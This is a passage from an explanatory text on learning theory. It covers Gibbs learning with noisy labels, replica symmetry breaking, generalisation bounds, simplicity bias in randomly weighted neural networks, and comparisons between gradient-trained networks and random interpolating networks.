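The altered weighting also led to a sampler that doesn't need message passing. A random walk can't use the product of powers of s directly, because the product is meaningless while some examples are misclassified. Straziota and colleagues therefore start from a penalty that tolerates errors and gradually deform it into −log s. With as many passes over the weights as there were weights, this walk found consistent hypotheses up to a load of about 0.55. Ordinary simulated annealing, which slowly lowers the temperature to approach the uniform distribution, continued to perform poorly as the number of weights grew.

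## When no hypothesis fits every example: noise and temperature

The learning curves so far mostly assumed correct labels and a teacher that the student could imitate, so the version space was never empty. Real labels contain mistakes, and even the best available hypothesis may err on new data. With enough examples, the lowest training error is then above zero. The Gibbs learner can still draw from the hypotheses that reach this lowest error (the ERM set), but they may form several separate regions.

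### One wrong label

In the earlier example of arrows on a page, if the true arrow is at 0° and the inputs are at −60°, 0° and 60°, the correct label is +1 for all three. The arrows that fit these labels lie between −30° and 30°, and one chosen at random from them has an expected risk of 0.08.

Now suppose that someone labels the middle input −1 by mistake. No arrow fits all three examples. The best arrows make one error, and they fill three arcs of 60° each, centred on 0°, 120° and 240°. Arrows in the first arc disagree only with the mistaken label. Those in the other two arcs reproduce the mistaken label and misclassify one of the other inputs. A randomly drawn arrow falls in one of these two arcs two times out of three, so its expected risk, measured against correct labels, rises to 0.47. Averaging the arrows doesn't help either, because those in the three arcs add up to zero.

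Finding a member of the ERM set also becomes much harder. If some perceptron fits every example, linear programming finds one quickly. *Robust Trainability of Single Neurons* (Hoeffgen, Simon and Van Horn, 1994) showed that when the rule to be learned is more complex than a half-space, a perceptron's minimum error is hard even to approximate to within a constant factor. The perceptron learning algorithm never stops on data that no perceptron fits.

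### When one overlap is not enough

The replica calculation for the perceptron could use a single overlap q for all pairs of students because the version space was convex. In the example with the wrong label, two arrows from the same arc are on average 20° apart and two from different arcs 120° apart, so one value of q can't describe both kinds of pair. Physicists call this replica symmetry breaking.

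The simplest remedy is to use two overlaps, one for students in the same piece of the ERM set and one for students in different pieces, along with the probability of each. If the pieces consist of smaller pieces, the calculation needs a third overlap, and each further level of division adds another. In the limit, the overlaps have a continuous distribution, which Giorgio Parisi introduced for disordered magnets.

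Large perceptrons seem to need this limit. In *Beyond storage capacity in a single model neuron*, Györgyi and Reimann study coin-toss labels at loads above 2, where no large perceptron can fit them all. Earlier work had shown that no finite number of overlaps gives a stable solution there. Györgyi and Reimann propose that Parisi's continuous scheme is exact, and their simulation came closer to its predictions than earlier simulations had. They also expect a similar breakdown when a student learns from enough examples of a teacher it can't imitate.

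The ERM set becomes extremely small. According to *Techniques of replica symmetry breaking and the storage problem*, above a load of 2 the logarithm of its measure, divided by the number of weights, falls to minus infinity, and two random members have an overlap of 1. The overlaps spread more widely only at positive temperature, when the learner may make some extra errors.

The symmetric calculation fails more visibly with binary weights. *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feedforward Neural Networks* reports that the calculated entropy always becomes negative at some finite load. The entropy is the logarithm of a number of hypotheses, so a negative value means fewer than one hypothesis, which is impossible because the ERM set always has at least one member.

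### Temperature and the cost of an error

Instead of allowing only the hypotheses with the fewest errors, a learner can give every hypothesis a weight that falls with its training error. The Gibbs posterior is the distribution

P(h) = μ(h) exp(−β ê(h))/Z,

where ê(h) is the training error of h, β is the inverse temperature and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. One more error among m examples multiplies the weight by e^(−β/m), so β corresponds to m/T in the formula exp(−k/T) from the first section.

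At β = 0 the data have no influence, and as β → ∞ the posterior approaches the Gibbs learner's uniform distribution over the ERM set. If the measure V of the ERM set is tiny, β may have to be far larger than m before the posterior is close to this limit, because the hypotheses outside the set can have up to e^(−β/m)/V times the total weight of those inside.

The same distribution solves a modified version of ERM. Among all distributions Q over hypotheses, it minimises

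average training error under Q + D(Q‖μ)/β,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also called the relative entropy. Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm*, give this as one reason to study the Gibbs posterior. To prove it, substitute the definition of P, which turns the expression into D(Q‖P)/β − (ln Z)/β. Only the first term depends on Q, and it is zero when Q = P and positive otherwise.

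Without the penalty, any distribution over the ERM set would be equally good. Even a vanishingly small penalty selects the one closest to μ, which is the uniform distribution that the Gibbs learner draws from.

Noise in the labels also suggests a particular temperature. Suppose each label is wrong with probability f, independently of the others. A hypothesis that disagrees with k of the m labels then gives them a probability of fᵏ(1 − f)ᵐ⁻ᵏ, so Bayes' rule multiplies its weight by f/(1 − f) for each error. This is the Gibbs posterior with

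β = m ln((1 − f)/f).

With 10% noise, each error divides a hypothesis's weight by 9, so β is about 2.2m. If the teacher is drawn from μ, teacher and student are again interchangeable at this temperature, and q equals R. The Bayes vote at this temperature is optimal, although a single draw may do better at another temperature. Zero temperature corresponds to labels without noise.

### Why fitting the noise can hurt

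In their 1992 paper, Seung and colleagues found that cooling the learner can increase its risk on an unrealisable rule, even as it reduces the training error. They also found that such rules can produce many equally good minima separated by high barriers.

A counting example shows how cooling can do harm. Suppose there are 10²⁰ hypotheses, of which 10¹⁰ are good and label every input correctly. The rest are bad and label inputs as if by independent coin tosses. The learner sees 100 examples, 10 of them mislabelled.

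Every good hypothesis makes 10 training errors. A bad one makes 50 on average, but there are so many bad ones that the best of them typically make only seven or eight. At zero temperature, the learner picks one of these and has a risk of 1/2. At very high temperature, its risk is also about 1/2, because only one hypothesis in 10¹⁰ is good. But if each error divides a hypothesis's weight by 9, the good hypotheses together outweigh the bad ones by about a million to one, and the risk is almost zero. The good hypotheses have most of the total weight for any divisor between about 2.1 and 2,000.

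A hypothesis can make fewer training errors than the true rule only by reproducing some of the wrong labels. This agreement is luck and doesn't carry over to new inputs. At a positive temperature, the large number of good hypotheses can outweigh the few extra training errors that each of them makes.

More data also solves the problem. With 1,000 examples and the same noise rate, the good hypotheses make 100 training errors and the best-fitting bad ones make about 350, so the ERM set contains only good hypotheses.

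### Two clusters

Even without labelling mistakes, the lowest possible risk can be above zero if the classes overlap. Belcher and colleagues analyse a simple case in which the labels y = +1 and y = −1 are equally likely. Each input is yΔt plus Gaussian noise of variance one in each of p directions, where t is a fixed vector of length one. The inputs therefore form two clusters, centred at Δt and −Δt.

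If a perceptron's weight vector has length one and overlap R with t, its weighted sum times the label is normal with mean ΔR and variance one. Its risk is therefore

r = Φ(−ΔR),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The lowest risk, at R = 1, is Φ(−Δ). This is 0.16 for Δ = 1, 0.023 for Δ = 2 and 0.0013 for Δ = 3.

A perceptron that only roughly approximates t can still have a low risk if the clusters are well separated. An overlap of 0.5 gives a risk of 0.07 for Δ = 3, but 0.33 in the isotropic teacher–student model, where the inputs favour no direction. Low-risk perceptrons are therefore far more common when the clusters are well separated. With 100 weights, about four random perceptrons in a million have a risk below 0.1 for Δ = 3, compared with about one in 10⁵² in the isotropic model.

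Belcher and colleagues calculated a learning curve for the Hebb rule, which adds up all the labelled examples. The sum has a part mΔ along t and a random part of length about √(mp), so

R ≈ 1/√(1 + p/(mΔ²)).

With 100 weights, the Hebb rule needs about 52 examples to reach a risk of 5% when Δ = 2, 5 when Δ = 3 and 2 when Δ = 4. The number of examples needed doubles when the number of weights doubles, but falls by a factor of about 40 when Δ rises from 2 to 4. Yet the clusters are hard to see in the raw distances. With 100 weights and Δ = 3, the centres are 6 units apart, while two examples from the same cluster are typically 14 apart.

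Belcher and colleagues think the isotropic model misleads about practical learning. Its dividing surface is arbitrary, and the distribution of inputs gives no information about where it lies, so a student needs a number of examples comparable to the number of weights before it predicts well. They believe that most practical problems involve classes that really differ, and that users want a good approximation rather than the best possible hypothesis.

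However, their learning curve is for a rule that suits this problem unusually well, because averaging the labelled examples is the natural way to estimate a cluster's centre. They did not calculate the Gibbs learner's curve, but the annealed approximation gives an estimate as long as some perceptron fits all the data. For large p, the typical overlap R maximises ½ ln(1 − R²) + α ln Φ(ΔR). The table shows the results at one example per weight.

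| Problem | Random consistent perceptron, annealed | Hebb rule | Lowest possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic teacher | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Clusters, Δ = 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Clusters, Δ = 2 | 0.17 | 0.037 | 0.023 |
| Clusters, Δ = 3 | 0.09 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

Greater separation between the clusters also helps Gibbs learning, but much less than it helps the Hebb rule. When the clusters are far apart, even a mediocre perceptron classifies most training examples correctly, so each example rules out few hypotheses. Belcher and colleagues write that the Hebb rule converges "somewhat faster" than Gibbs learning in this case, but for Δ = 3 the estimated risks differ by a factor of about 40. Their argument about easy approximation is therefore much stronger for a rule that uses the clusters than for a randomly chosen perceptron that fits the training data.

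*Variational Bounds for Perceptron Learning from Structured Data* (Camilli, Contucci and colleagues, 2026) treats the same two clusters at positive temperature. It replaces the number of errors with a smooth convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression, and adds a penalty on large weights. The resulting distribution over weights has a single peak, so it can't break into separate pieces. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on the limit of (ln Z)/p that differ only in the order of two optimisations. In numerical checks with the logistic loss, the order made no apparent difference. At zero temperature, the formula for the risk again reduces to Φ(−ΔR).

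Camilli and colleagues also recall an earlier finding that fitting the data too closely is harmful in this model. With a weak penalty, the risk peaks near the load at which the perceptron can no longer fit all the examples, and strengthening the penalty gradually removes the peak. For their separation of Δ = 1, the standard condition for separating Gaussian data puts this load at about 3.7. They give it as 2, which is the value for labels assigned by coin toss.

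### The gap between training error and risk

With noisy data, a low training error may come partly from fitting the noise, so we also want to know how far the risk lies above it. Aminian and colleagues proved an exact formula for this generalisation gap, averaged over training sets and draws from the Gibbs posterior:

expected risk − expected training error = I/β.

Here I = D(J‖K) + D(K‖J) is the symmetrised information between the training data and the hypothesis, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. J and K are distributions over pairs of a training set and a hypothesis. The learner draws the hypothesis using the training set in the pair under J, and using a separate, independently drawn training set under K. The first term, D(J‖K), is the usual mutual information.

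The proof uses the fact that J and K have the same marginal distributions of training sets and hypotheses. I is therefore the average of ln P(h) under J minus its average under K, where P is the Gibbs posterior for the training set in the pair. We can write ln P(h) = ln μ(h) − β ê(h) − ln Z. The terms with μ and Z have the same average under J and K and cancel, so I equals β times the difference between the average of ê under K and its average under J. The average under K is the expected risk, because there the hypothesis is independent of the training set, and the average under J is the expected training error.

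For example, suppose there is one training example, labelled by a coin toss, and two hypotheses, one that always predicts +1 and one that always predicts −1. The learner picks the hypothesis that fits with probability s = 1/(1 + e^(−β)). The risk is 1/2 and the expected training error is 1 − s, so the gap is s − 1/2. The symmetrised information is β(s − 1/2), which agrees with the formula. As β grows, the gap approaches 1/2 while the information goes to infinity, so at zero temperature the formula makes sense only as a limit.

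The formula is exact but requires knowing how strongly the hypothesis depends on the data. A simpler bound in the 2025 paper by Maurer needs only β, m and the training error. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set and the draw,

κ(ê, r) ≤ [β + ln(2√m/δ)]/m,

where ê and r are the training error and risk of the drawn hypothesis, and κ(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how far apart two error rates are. The bound is useful when β is much smaller than m. But then a single extra error hardly changes a hypothesis's weight, and the training error may be high. At zero temperature β is infinite and the bound says nothing. No bound that ignores the data could do better, because it must also cover coin-toss labels, on which a flexible learner can reach zero training error with a risk of 1/2.

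Maurer's low-temperature result takes the data into account. Let M(e) be the measure of all hypotheses with a training error of at most e. The result replaces β in the bound with the smallest value, over all s, of

βs + ln(1/M(ê + s)).

Setting s = 1 gives β again, because every hypothesis has a training error of at most 1. Setting s = 0 gives ln(1/M(ê)), which is at most ln(1/V) at any temperature. So if V is positive, the bound stays finite as β → ∞.

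In the counting example with 10²⁰ hypotheses, dividing the weight by 9 for each error corresponds to β = 220. For a good hypothesis and δ = 0.05, the simple bound on the risk with noisy labels is 0.94, and the low-temperature bound is 0.45. The low-temperature bound is far above the true risk of 0.10, but it is below the risk of guessing.

The measure M counts all hypotheses with few enough errors, even if they lie in separate pieces. A hypothesis from a small piece therefore gets a better guarantee if the other pieces are large. Maurer calls this "at first puzzling", but it makes sense because the guarantee is for a random draw, and the learner seldom draws from the small piece when the others are large.

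V is positive if the data have a margin, meaning that some hypothesis classifies every example correctly with room to spare. Small changes to its weights then leave all the labels unchanged, so a region of hypotheses fits the data. Maurer proves this for classifiers whose output varies continuously with the weights and includes an adjustable constant, if the reference measure has positive density everywhere. In a version for noisy data, which ignores a share e of the examples, M(e) is positive if some hypothesis classifies the rest correctly with room to spare.

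A positive measure can still be too small to give a useful bound, as it is for coin-toss labels. Noise also weakens the bound for a given measure. With 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and V = e⁻¹⁰⁰, a zero-temperature draw with no training errors has a risk of at most 0.011. If the lowest training error is 0.10, the bound for the same measure rises to 0.15.

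## What "equally likely" means for a neural network: weights or functions

For the perceptron, treating all weight directions as equally likely was a natural choice of reference measure. The choice is less clear for a network with hidden layers, because many settings of its weights compute the same function. One can treat either all functions or all weight settings as equally likely. A random hypothesis that fits the data predicts new inputs no better than guessing if all functions are equally likely, but it can do much better if all weight settings are.

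### Every function equally likely

Suppose each input is a list of seven binary digits. There are 128 such inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸ functions that assign +1 or −1 to each. If the learner sees the labels of 64 inputs, 2⁶⁴ functions fit, one for every way of labelling the other 64. On any unseen input, exactly half of these functions give the label +1, so a uniformly chosen one has a 50% chance of being wrong there, whatever the teacher is. Each new label halves the version space and so gives the learner one full bit of information, but only about its own input.

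In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues used this learner as a baseline for neural networks on the same 128 inputs. The networks could express almost any of the functions, yet they did far better than the baseline on simple targets.

### Every weight setting equally likely

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, explain the difference with a toy example in which program-like descriptions of functions replace the weights. Suppose each hypothesis is a string of 1,000 bits, and everything after the first end marker has no effect. A function with a 30-bit description, marker included, leaves the other 970 bits free, so at least 2⁹⁷⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings compute it, and a random string does so with probability at least 2⁻³⁰. A function that needs all 1,000 bits has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Choosing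 uniformly among strings therefore strongly favours functions with short descriptions.

This advantage depends on the redundancy. If every string in the list of hypotheses stopped at its end marker and computed a different function, choosing a string uniformly would again be the same as choosing a function uniformly.

### How strongly random networks favour simple functions

Neural networks have redundancy of this kind, but one has to measure how much it favours simple functions. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) did so in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, using a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. They drew up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared very often, whereas the sample would almost certainly have contained no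 function twice if all 2¹²⁸ functions had been equally likely. Changing the distribution of the weights made little difference.

The frequencies followed Zipf's law: the function of rank k has probability about 1/(89k), so the most common function takes up about 1% of weight space. If the law holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, though a sample of ten billion can directly confirm only about ten of these.

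The common functions were all simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured complexity with a Lempel–Ziv method, which roughly counts the new patterns in the list of a function's 128 outputs. They also cite a general bound from information theory, which states that a function with complexity K has probability at most 2^(−aK+b), where the constants a and b depend on the network. The bound implies that if some functions are much more likely than others, the likely ones must be simple, but it does not prove that a network has such a bias.

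A bias towards simple functions can also be outweighed by the number of complex ones, since there are about 2ᴷ functions of complexity K. If each function has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and all levels of complexity are about equally likely. With a slightly weaker bias, such as 2^(−0.9K), the functions of complexity 120 are together about a thousand times as likely as those of complexity 20.

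Mingard and colleagues tested this by weakening the bias. They used ten-layer networks with tanh activations, where a wider spread of initial weights makes complex functions more likely. With a standard deviation of 1, the total probability was nearly the same at every level of complexity. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions were more likely in total because there were so many more of them.

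They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs. On simple targets, the networks with the wider spread had a much higher risk. On very complex targets, both did badly. Fully connected networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images also did worse as the spread increased.

Mingard and colleagues trained these networks by a form of gradient descent, so a wider spread of initial weights could also have changed how training proceeded. To separate this effect from the bias of random weights, they predicted the complexity of the learned functions without simulating training. They multiplied the share of random networks at each complexity by the survival probability from the annealed approximation, (1 − r)ᵐ, averaged over the five functions of that complexity with the lowest risk r. The predictions matched the main features of the trained networks for three targets and several training-set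 sizes. This supports the view that the bias of random weights caused most of the difference.

However, a function is simple only by some standard. Mingard and colleagues suggest a link between a network's bias and Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that favours hypotheses with short computer programs. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) objects to treating this bias as a stand-in for one universal preference for simplicity, because any predictor corresponds to some way of assigning description lengths and so has some simplicity bias. No bias helps when averaged over all possible targets, so in practice it matters whether the functions a network favours resemble the ones it has to learn.

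### A class of about 1/P hypotheses

One can turn such a bias into a guarantee without defining simplicity. Let P be the probability that a random weight setting computes the teacher's function. Suppose guess-and-check lists its random draws before it gets any data, then returns the first draw that fits the training examples. A draw that computes the teacher's function fits every training set, so the learner never goes past the first such draw, which on average is number 1/P on the list.

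The learner is therefore choosing from about 1/P hypotheses that do not depend on the data. The union bound for a finite class then applies with 1/P in place of the number of hypotheses, so the number of examples needed grows as ln(1/P). The list's length is itself random, but a list of ln(1/δ)/P draws contains a match with probability at least 1 − δ, and this extra factor adds very little to the logarithm. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that a random draw has a risk below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

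m > [ln(1/P) + 3 ln(2/δ)]/ε.

For the function with a 30-bit description, a risk of 10% and δ = 0.05, this gives about 320 examples. The union bound over all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings requires about 7,000.

The PAC-Bayes bound gives a similar result. Weights that compute the teacher's function are always in the version space, so the version space's measure V is at least P, and the average risk over it is at most ln(1/(Pδ))/m. The advantage of using P instead of V is that one can sometimes bound P before any data arrive, by counting weights.

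The guarantee relies on drawing the weight setting at random. A learner that searched for the single most probable setting would gain nothing from the redundancy, because all settings are equally probable.

### Wide students and narrow teachers

Buzaglo and colleagues use this count to explain why a very large network need not overfit. Suppose the teacher is a network with few hidden units and the student has the same number of layers but many more units. Each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability.

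With one hidden layer and no constant terms, a student computes the teacher's function if some of its hidden units copy the teacher's and all the others have an outgoing weight of zero. The incoming weights of those other units can take any value. For d inputs, k teacher units and K student units, this fixes dk incoming weights and K outgoing ones, so

P ≥ Q^−(dk + K).

For example, take 100 inputs, 5 teacher units, 1,000 student units and 16 possible values per weight. The student has 101,000 weights, but only 1,500 of them need particular values. The table shows how many examples guarantee a risk of 10% with δ = 0.05.

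| Learner | Weights that count | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any consistent network with 5 hidden units | 505 | 14,000 |
| Random consistent network with 1,000 hidden units | 1,500 | 42,000 |
| Any consistent network with 1,000 hidden units | 101,000 | 2,800,000 |

The random student needs about three times as many examples as a learner that is given the teacher's size, but far fewer than the union bound for the student's own size requires. A wider student still needs more examples, because each extra hidden unit adds one weight that must be zero. Doubling the student's width to 2,000 raises the number needed to about 69,000.

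In deeper networks, extra width adds more to the number of weights that count, because the extra units in one layer must have no effect on any of the copied units in the next. That number is then roughly the geometric mean of the number of weights in the teacher and the number in the student. If every unit has its own scaling factor, as in some common designs, setting that one factor to zero switches the unit off, so the number added is again proportional to the width.

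Nobody knows how narrow the teacher is for real data, so Buzaglo and colleagues used the size of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to calculate how narrow it would have to be. For their bound to explain a risk of 30% for the image classifier ResNet18, there must be a teacher with an eighth of ResNet18's channels and about 241,000 weights. They note that ordinary training might not find such a network even if it exists. A perfect classifier this small would be surprising, since the full-size one gets 30% of new images wrong. Another version of the bound allows imperfect teachers, but the number of examples needed for a risk of ε then grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

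With continuous weights, exact copies have probability zero, so the argument needs a region of weights that all behave almost like the teacher. Buzaglo and colleagues found one for networks with a single hidden layer, on the assumption that the training inputs keep some distance from the boundaries where units change their response. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended the result to networks of any depth with ReLU units, which output zero for negative sums. If a network of width w and depth d approximates the teacher, a random student of width W and depth D that fits the data is off by more than a set tolerance on a share of inputs of at most about

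wdWD/m,

apart from logarithmic factors. The number of weights in the student grows as W²D, so this again depends on much less than its full size.

Madhow and Wang also allow some corrupted labels. Their proof extends the small network with units that produce a narrow spike at each corrupted example. The somewhat larger network fits all the data and is still right almost everywhere else. If a fixed share of the labels is corrupted, the bound is about W times that share, so for a student 1,000 units wide it is useful only if fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong.

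### When more width removes the advantage

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that performance can get worse with width, which a worsening bound alone does not show. The learner must recover a low-rank matrix, meaning one with a simple structure, from fewer measurements than it has entries. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the entries. The learner writes the matrix as a product of random weight matrices, sometimes with an activation function between them.

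For linear, tanh and similar activations, a random student that fits the measurements does worse as the width grows. In the limit, it predicts new measurements no better than a student drawn without looking at the data. With two linear layers, this happens because each entry of the product matrix is a sum with one term per hidden unit, so by the central limit theorem the entries of a very wide network behave like independent Gaussian variables. Fitting some measurements then gives no information about measurements orthogonal to them. A uniform choice among Boolean functions has the same problem.

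Depth has the opposite effect. Alexander and colleagues proved that for linear networks with suitably rescaled Gaussian weights, a random student's predictions become perfect as the number of layers grows. This is probably because a product of many random matrices is close to rank one, which suits a low-rank target. So whether random weights favour the right functions depends on both the architecture and the target.

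### Exactly zero error after finitely many examples

For real-valued outputs, a random student can reach a risk of exactly zero. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, proved this under three main assumptions:

- The labels have no noise, and some setting of the student's weights reproduces the teacher exactly.
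- The outputs of both networks are analytic, which means that a power series describes them around every point. This holds for tanh and sigmoid units but not for ReLU.
- The inputs come from a continuous distribution.

The proof counts dimensions. Let p be the number of weights and t the dimension of the set of weights that compute the teacher's function. Each example gives an equation that the weights must satisfy. For weights that do not compute the teacher's function, each new equation almost certainly lowers the dimension of the set that still fits, so after m examples it is at most p − m. Weights that do compute it satisfy every equation, and their set keeps its dimension t. Once p − m is less than t, the wrong solutions are like a line drawn on a sheet of paper, with no area. A random draw from all the solutions then gives the teacher's function with probability one. This happens at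 the latest when

m = p − t + 1.

Redundancy again compensates for size, since adding weights that leave the function unchanged raises p and t equally. The weight settings that fit the training data form a surface with zero volume in weight space, so "random" here means drawn from a distribution with a density over that surface.

For a fully connected student with the teacher's depth, the bound on the threshold is one more than the number of weights that Buzaglo and colleagues' copying argument has to fix. With constant terms included, this is 1,507 examples in the example with 1,000 hidden units, far below the 42,000 needed to guarantee a risk of 10% from binary labels. The difference is that an exact real number can carry unlimited information, while a binary label carries at most one bit and gives an inequality instead of an equation. This is also why the theorem doesn't conflict with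 the perceptron's learning curve, which falls as 0.625/α and never reaches zero.

Yoshida and colleagues tested the theorem on deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions. The teacher had two inputs, five hidden units and one output, with 21 weights in all, so the bound was 22 examples for students of any size. The students had two, four or six layers, with ten units in each hidden layer. For every training-set size, they used guess-and-check to collect 1,000 students with a training loss below 0.01. The test losses were consistent with the bound at all three depths.

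This test was easy, because a linear network with two inputs and one output can only compute a flat surface, which three numbers describe, however many layers it has. Three examples that don't lie on a line therefore determine the function. The exact value of t is p − 3, so the theorem gives a threshold of 4. The figure of 22 comes from a cruder estimate of t.

The students in the experiment also fitted the data only approximately. For this case, Yoshida and colleagues prove that weights drawn within a small distance η of the exact solutions have a squared error of at most (qη)², where q is an upper bound on how fast the output changes with the weights. The probability of failure is proportional to η, but the theorem gives no value for the constant of proportionality, so it does not show how close the fit must be.

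### Whether the volume explanation is circular

The volume hypothesis is the claim that good solutions fill most of the weight space that fits the data. Pakman and colleagues object that, as a basic explanation, it is "either tautological or ill-defined". Whether a solution generalises depends on labels outside the training set. Reversing the labels of all unseen inputs would turn the best solutions into the worst without changing the network, the training data or the volume of any region. Saying that good solutions have a large volume therefore only restates that a random solution does well.

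Pakman and colleagues think the explanation should start from simplicity bias. The probability that random weights compute each function depends only on the network and the distribution of its weights, so one can measure it before choosing a target, as Valle Pérez and colleagues did by counting. If the target is among the functions that the network favours, a large volume of good solutions follows. This explanation is falsifiable, and when Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias, the risk rose on simple targets, as it predicts. But the bias explains only part of the result, because it doesn't explain why real targets are simple in the relevant sense.

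### The volume around a trained network

Counting functions is impossible for large networks. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, instead estimate the probability that random initial weights would be close enough to a trained network's weights to behave like it. Starting from the trained weights, they move in a random direction until the network's outputs differ from the original outputs by more than a small cutoff, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They repeat this in many directions and use the distances to estimate the region's volume, giving more weight to places where the initial distribution is denser.

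For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimate was one in 10 to the power of 360 million, or about 12 decimal digits per weight. The estimate depends strongly on the cutoff. The measured trend implies that a cutoff 100 times looser would make the region about 10 to the power of 31 million times larger.

The estimate is also probably too low. In a space with millions of dimensions, the few directions in which the region extends furthest account for almost all of its volume, and a random direction is very unlikely to be one of them. Scherlis and Belrose reduced this error by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the oversampling, but they don't know how close the result is to the true volume. The estimate also can't simply replace P in the bound on the number of examples, because weights far away may compute the same function. For instance, swapping two hidden units changes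 the weights but not the outputs.

Comparisons between networks may be more informative than the absolute figures. Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10 and "poisoned" one of them by rewarding it for errors on a separate set of images. Both fitted the training data well, but the poisoned network generalised worse, and at the end of training the region around it was smaller. Its region had been larger for much of the training, and became smaller only after about 30,000 steps, when the network began to overfit.

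The Gibbs learner's risk depends on the total volume of solutions at each level of risk, and measuring the region around one network at a time does not give that total. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that solutions with small individual volumes can still fill a lot of space if there are many of them. A random draw could therefore be more likely to find a bad solution than a good one, even if the region around each bad solution is smaller.

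## Whether gradient-trained networks match random interpolating networks

The usual way to train a large neural network is gradient descent, which starts from random weights and takes many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The loss is a smooth measure of how far the network's outputs are from the training labels. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the direction from a small random batch of examples at each step. Gibbs learning instead draws weights at random until a set of them fits the data, which nobody does for large networks. It is a good model of gradient descent only if gradient descent generalises about as well as a random draw from the interpolating networks, the ones that fit all the training examples.

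Belcher and colleagues considered it a reasonable first guess that gradient-trained networks match random interpolating networks. They saw no obvious bias in the training algorithm and plenty of randomness in the batches and initial weights. But they called Gibbs learning a simplistic idealisation and said someone still had to check whether it misses parts of training that strongly affect performance.

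A network trained from a random starting point isn't necessarily a uniform draw from the networks that fit the data. Suppose a single weight can lie anywhere between 0 and 10, and the values from 0 to 1 and from 6 to 10 fit the data. A uniform draw from these values falls in the first interval 20% of the time. If training instead starts at a random point between 0 and 10 and moves to the nearest value that fits, it ends in the first interval 35% of the time. The chance that gradient descent reaches a solution depends on how many starting points lead there, which can differ from how much space the solution fills.

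### A preference for wide margins

The best-understood bias of gradient descent is towards large margins. For a perceptron with weights w, the logistic loss on a labelled example z (the input times its label) is ln(1 + e^(−w·z)). Once every example is on the correct side, longer weights reduce the loss further, so training continues. Each example then affects the weight updates with a strength of about e^(−w·z), so an example whose w·z is larger by 5 has less than 1% of the effect. The examples closest to the dividing surface therefore determine nearly all further updates, which move the surface away from them.

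Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that training converges to the maximum-margin perceptron. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, cite this as an example of implicit bias, a preference that comes from the training method and is not written into the loss. On the unstructured inputs of the teacher–student model, this bias would lower the risk at large loads by 20%.

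Gradient descent may also favour flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. The University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions* describes work attributing this preference to instabilities during training. Peleg and Hein think it is unclear how much flatness matters for generalisation.

### Early results in favour of random draws

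The first direct comparisons were of whole functions rather than average risk. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained networks on a Boolean target with two variants of SGD and recorded which functions the networks reached. The probability that training reached each function was close to their estimate of the probability that a random draw of weights that fit the data would give that function.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, did the same on a larger scale. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 MNIST images to tell odd digits from even ones. They repeated this a million times, stopping each run after the first pass through the data with no training errors, and recorded how each network labelled the same 100 test images. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to label them.

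Drawing random weights that fit 10,000 images is impossible in practice, so Mingard and colleagues sampled from a Gaussian process, the distribution over functions that random networks approach as their layers become infinitely wide. A few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the results of either method, and the two methods usually produced a given labelling with frequencies within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the random draws. A different optimiser, with training continued for 64 passes after the network fitted the data, reached 1.53%. Trained networks also had the lower error on a small set of radar measurements, at 4.59% compared with 5.41% for the random draws.

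The similar averages are good evidence for the claim, but the match between whole labellings adds less evidence than it seems to. The researchers found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so two methods that misclassify each image about equally often will produce the same labellings with similar frequencies. Some images are also probably hard for any good classifier.

They also sampled functions differently from the Gibbs learner. To obtain these averages, they treated the labels as +1 and −1 and sampled functions whose outputs on the training images were close to those values. The Gibbs learner requires only that each output have the correct sign, so it also accepts functions that barely classify some images correctly.

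In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues trained finite-width networks by guess-and-check and by a search method that needs no gradients. On the small training sets for which this is feasible, they found test accuracy comparable to that of SGD. They concluded that networks can generalise without any special help from gradient descent.

### A better starting point for SGD

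Peleg and Hein repeated the guess-and-check experiments and traced the apparent tie to the initial weights. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights this large give large outputs, so the loss is already tiny when the network first classifies every example correctly, and training almost stops. This leaves the network with a much smaller margin than it would reach from standard, smaller initial weights.

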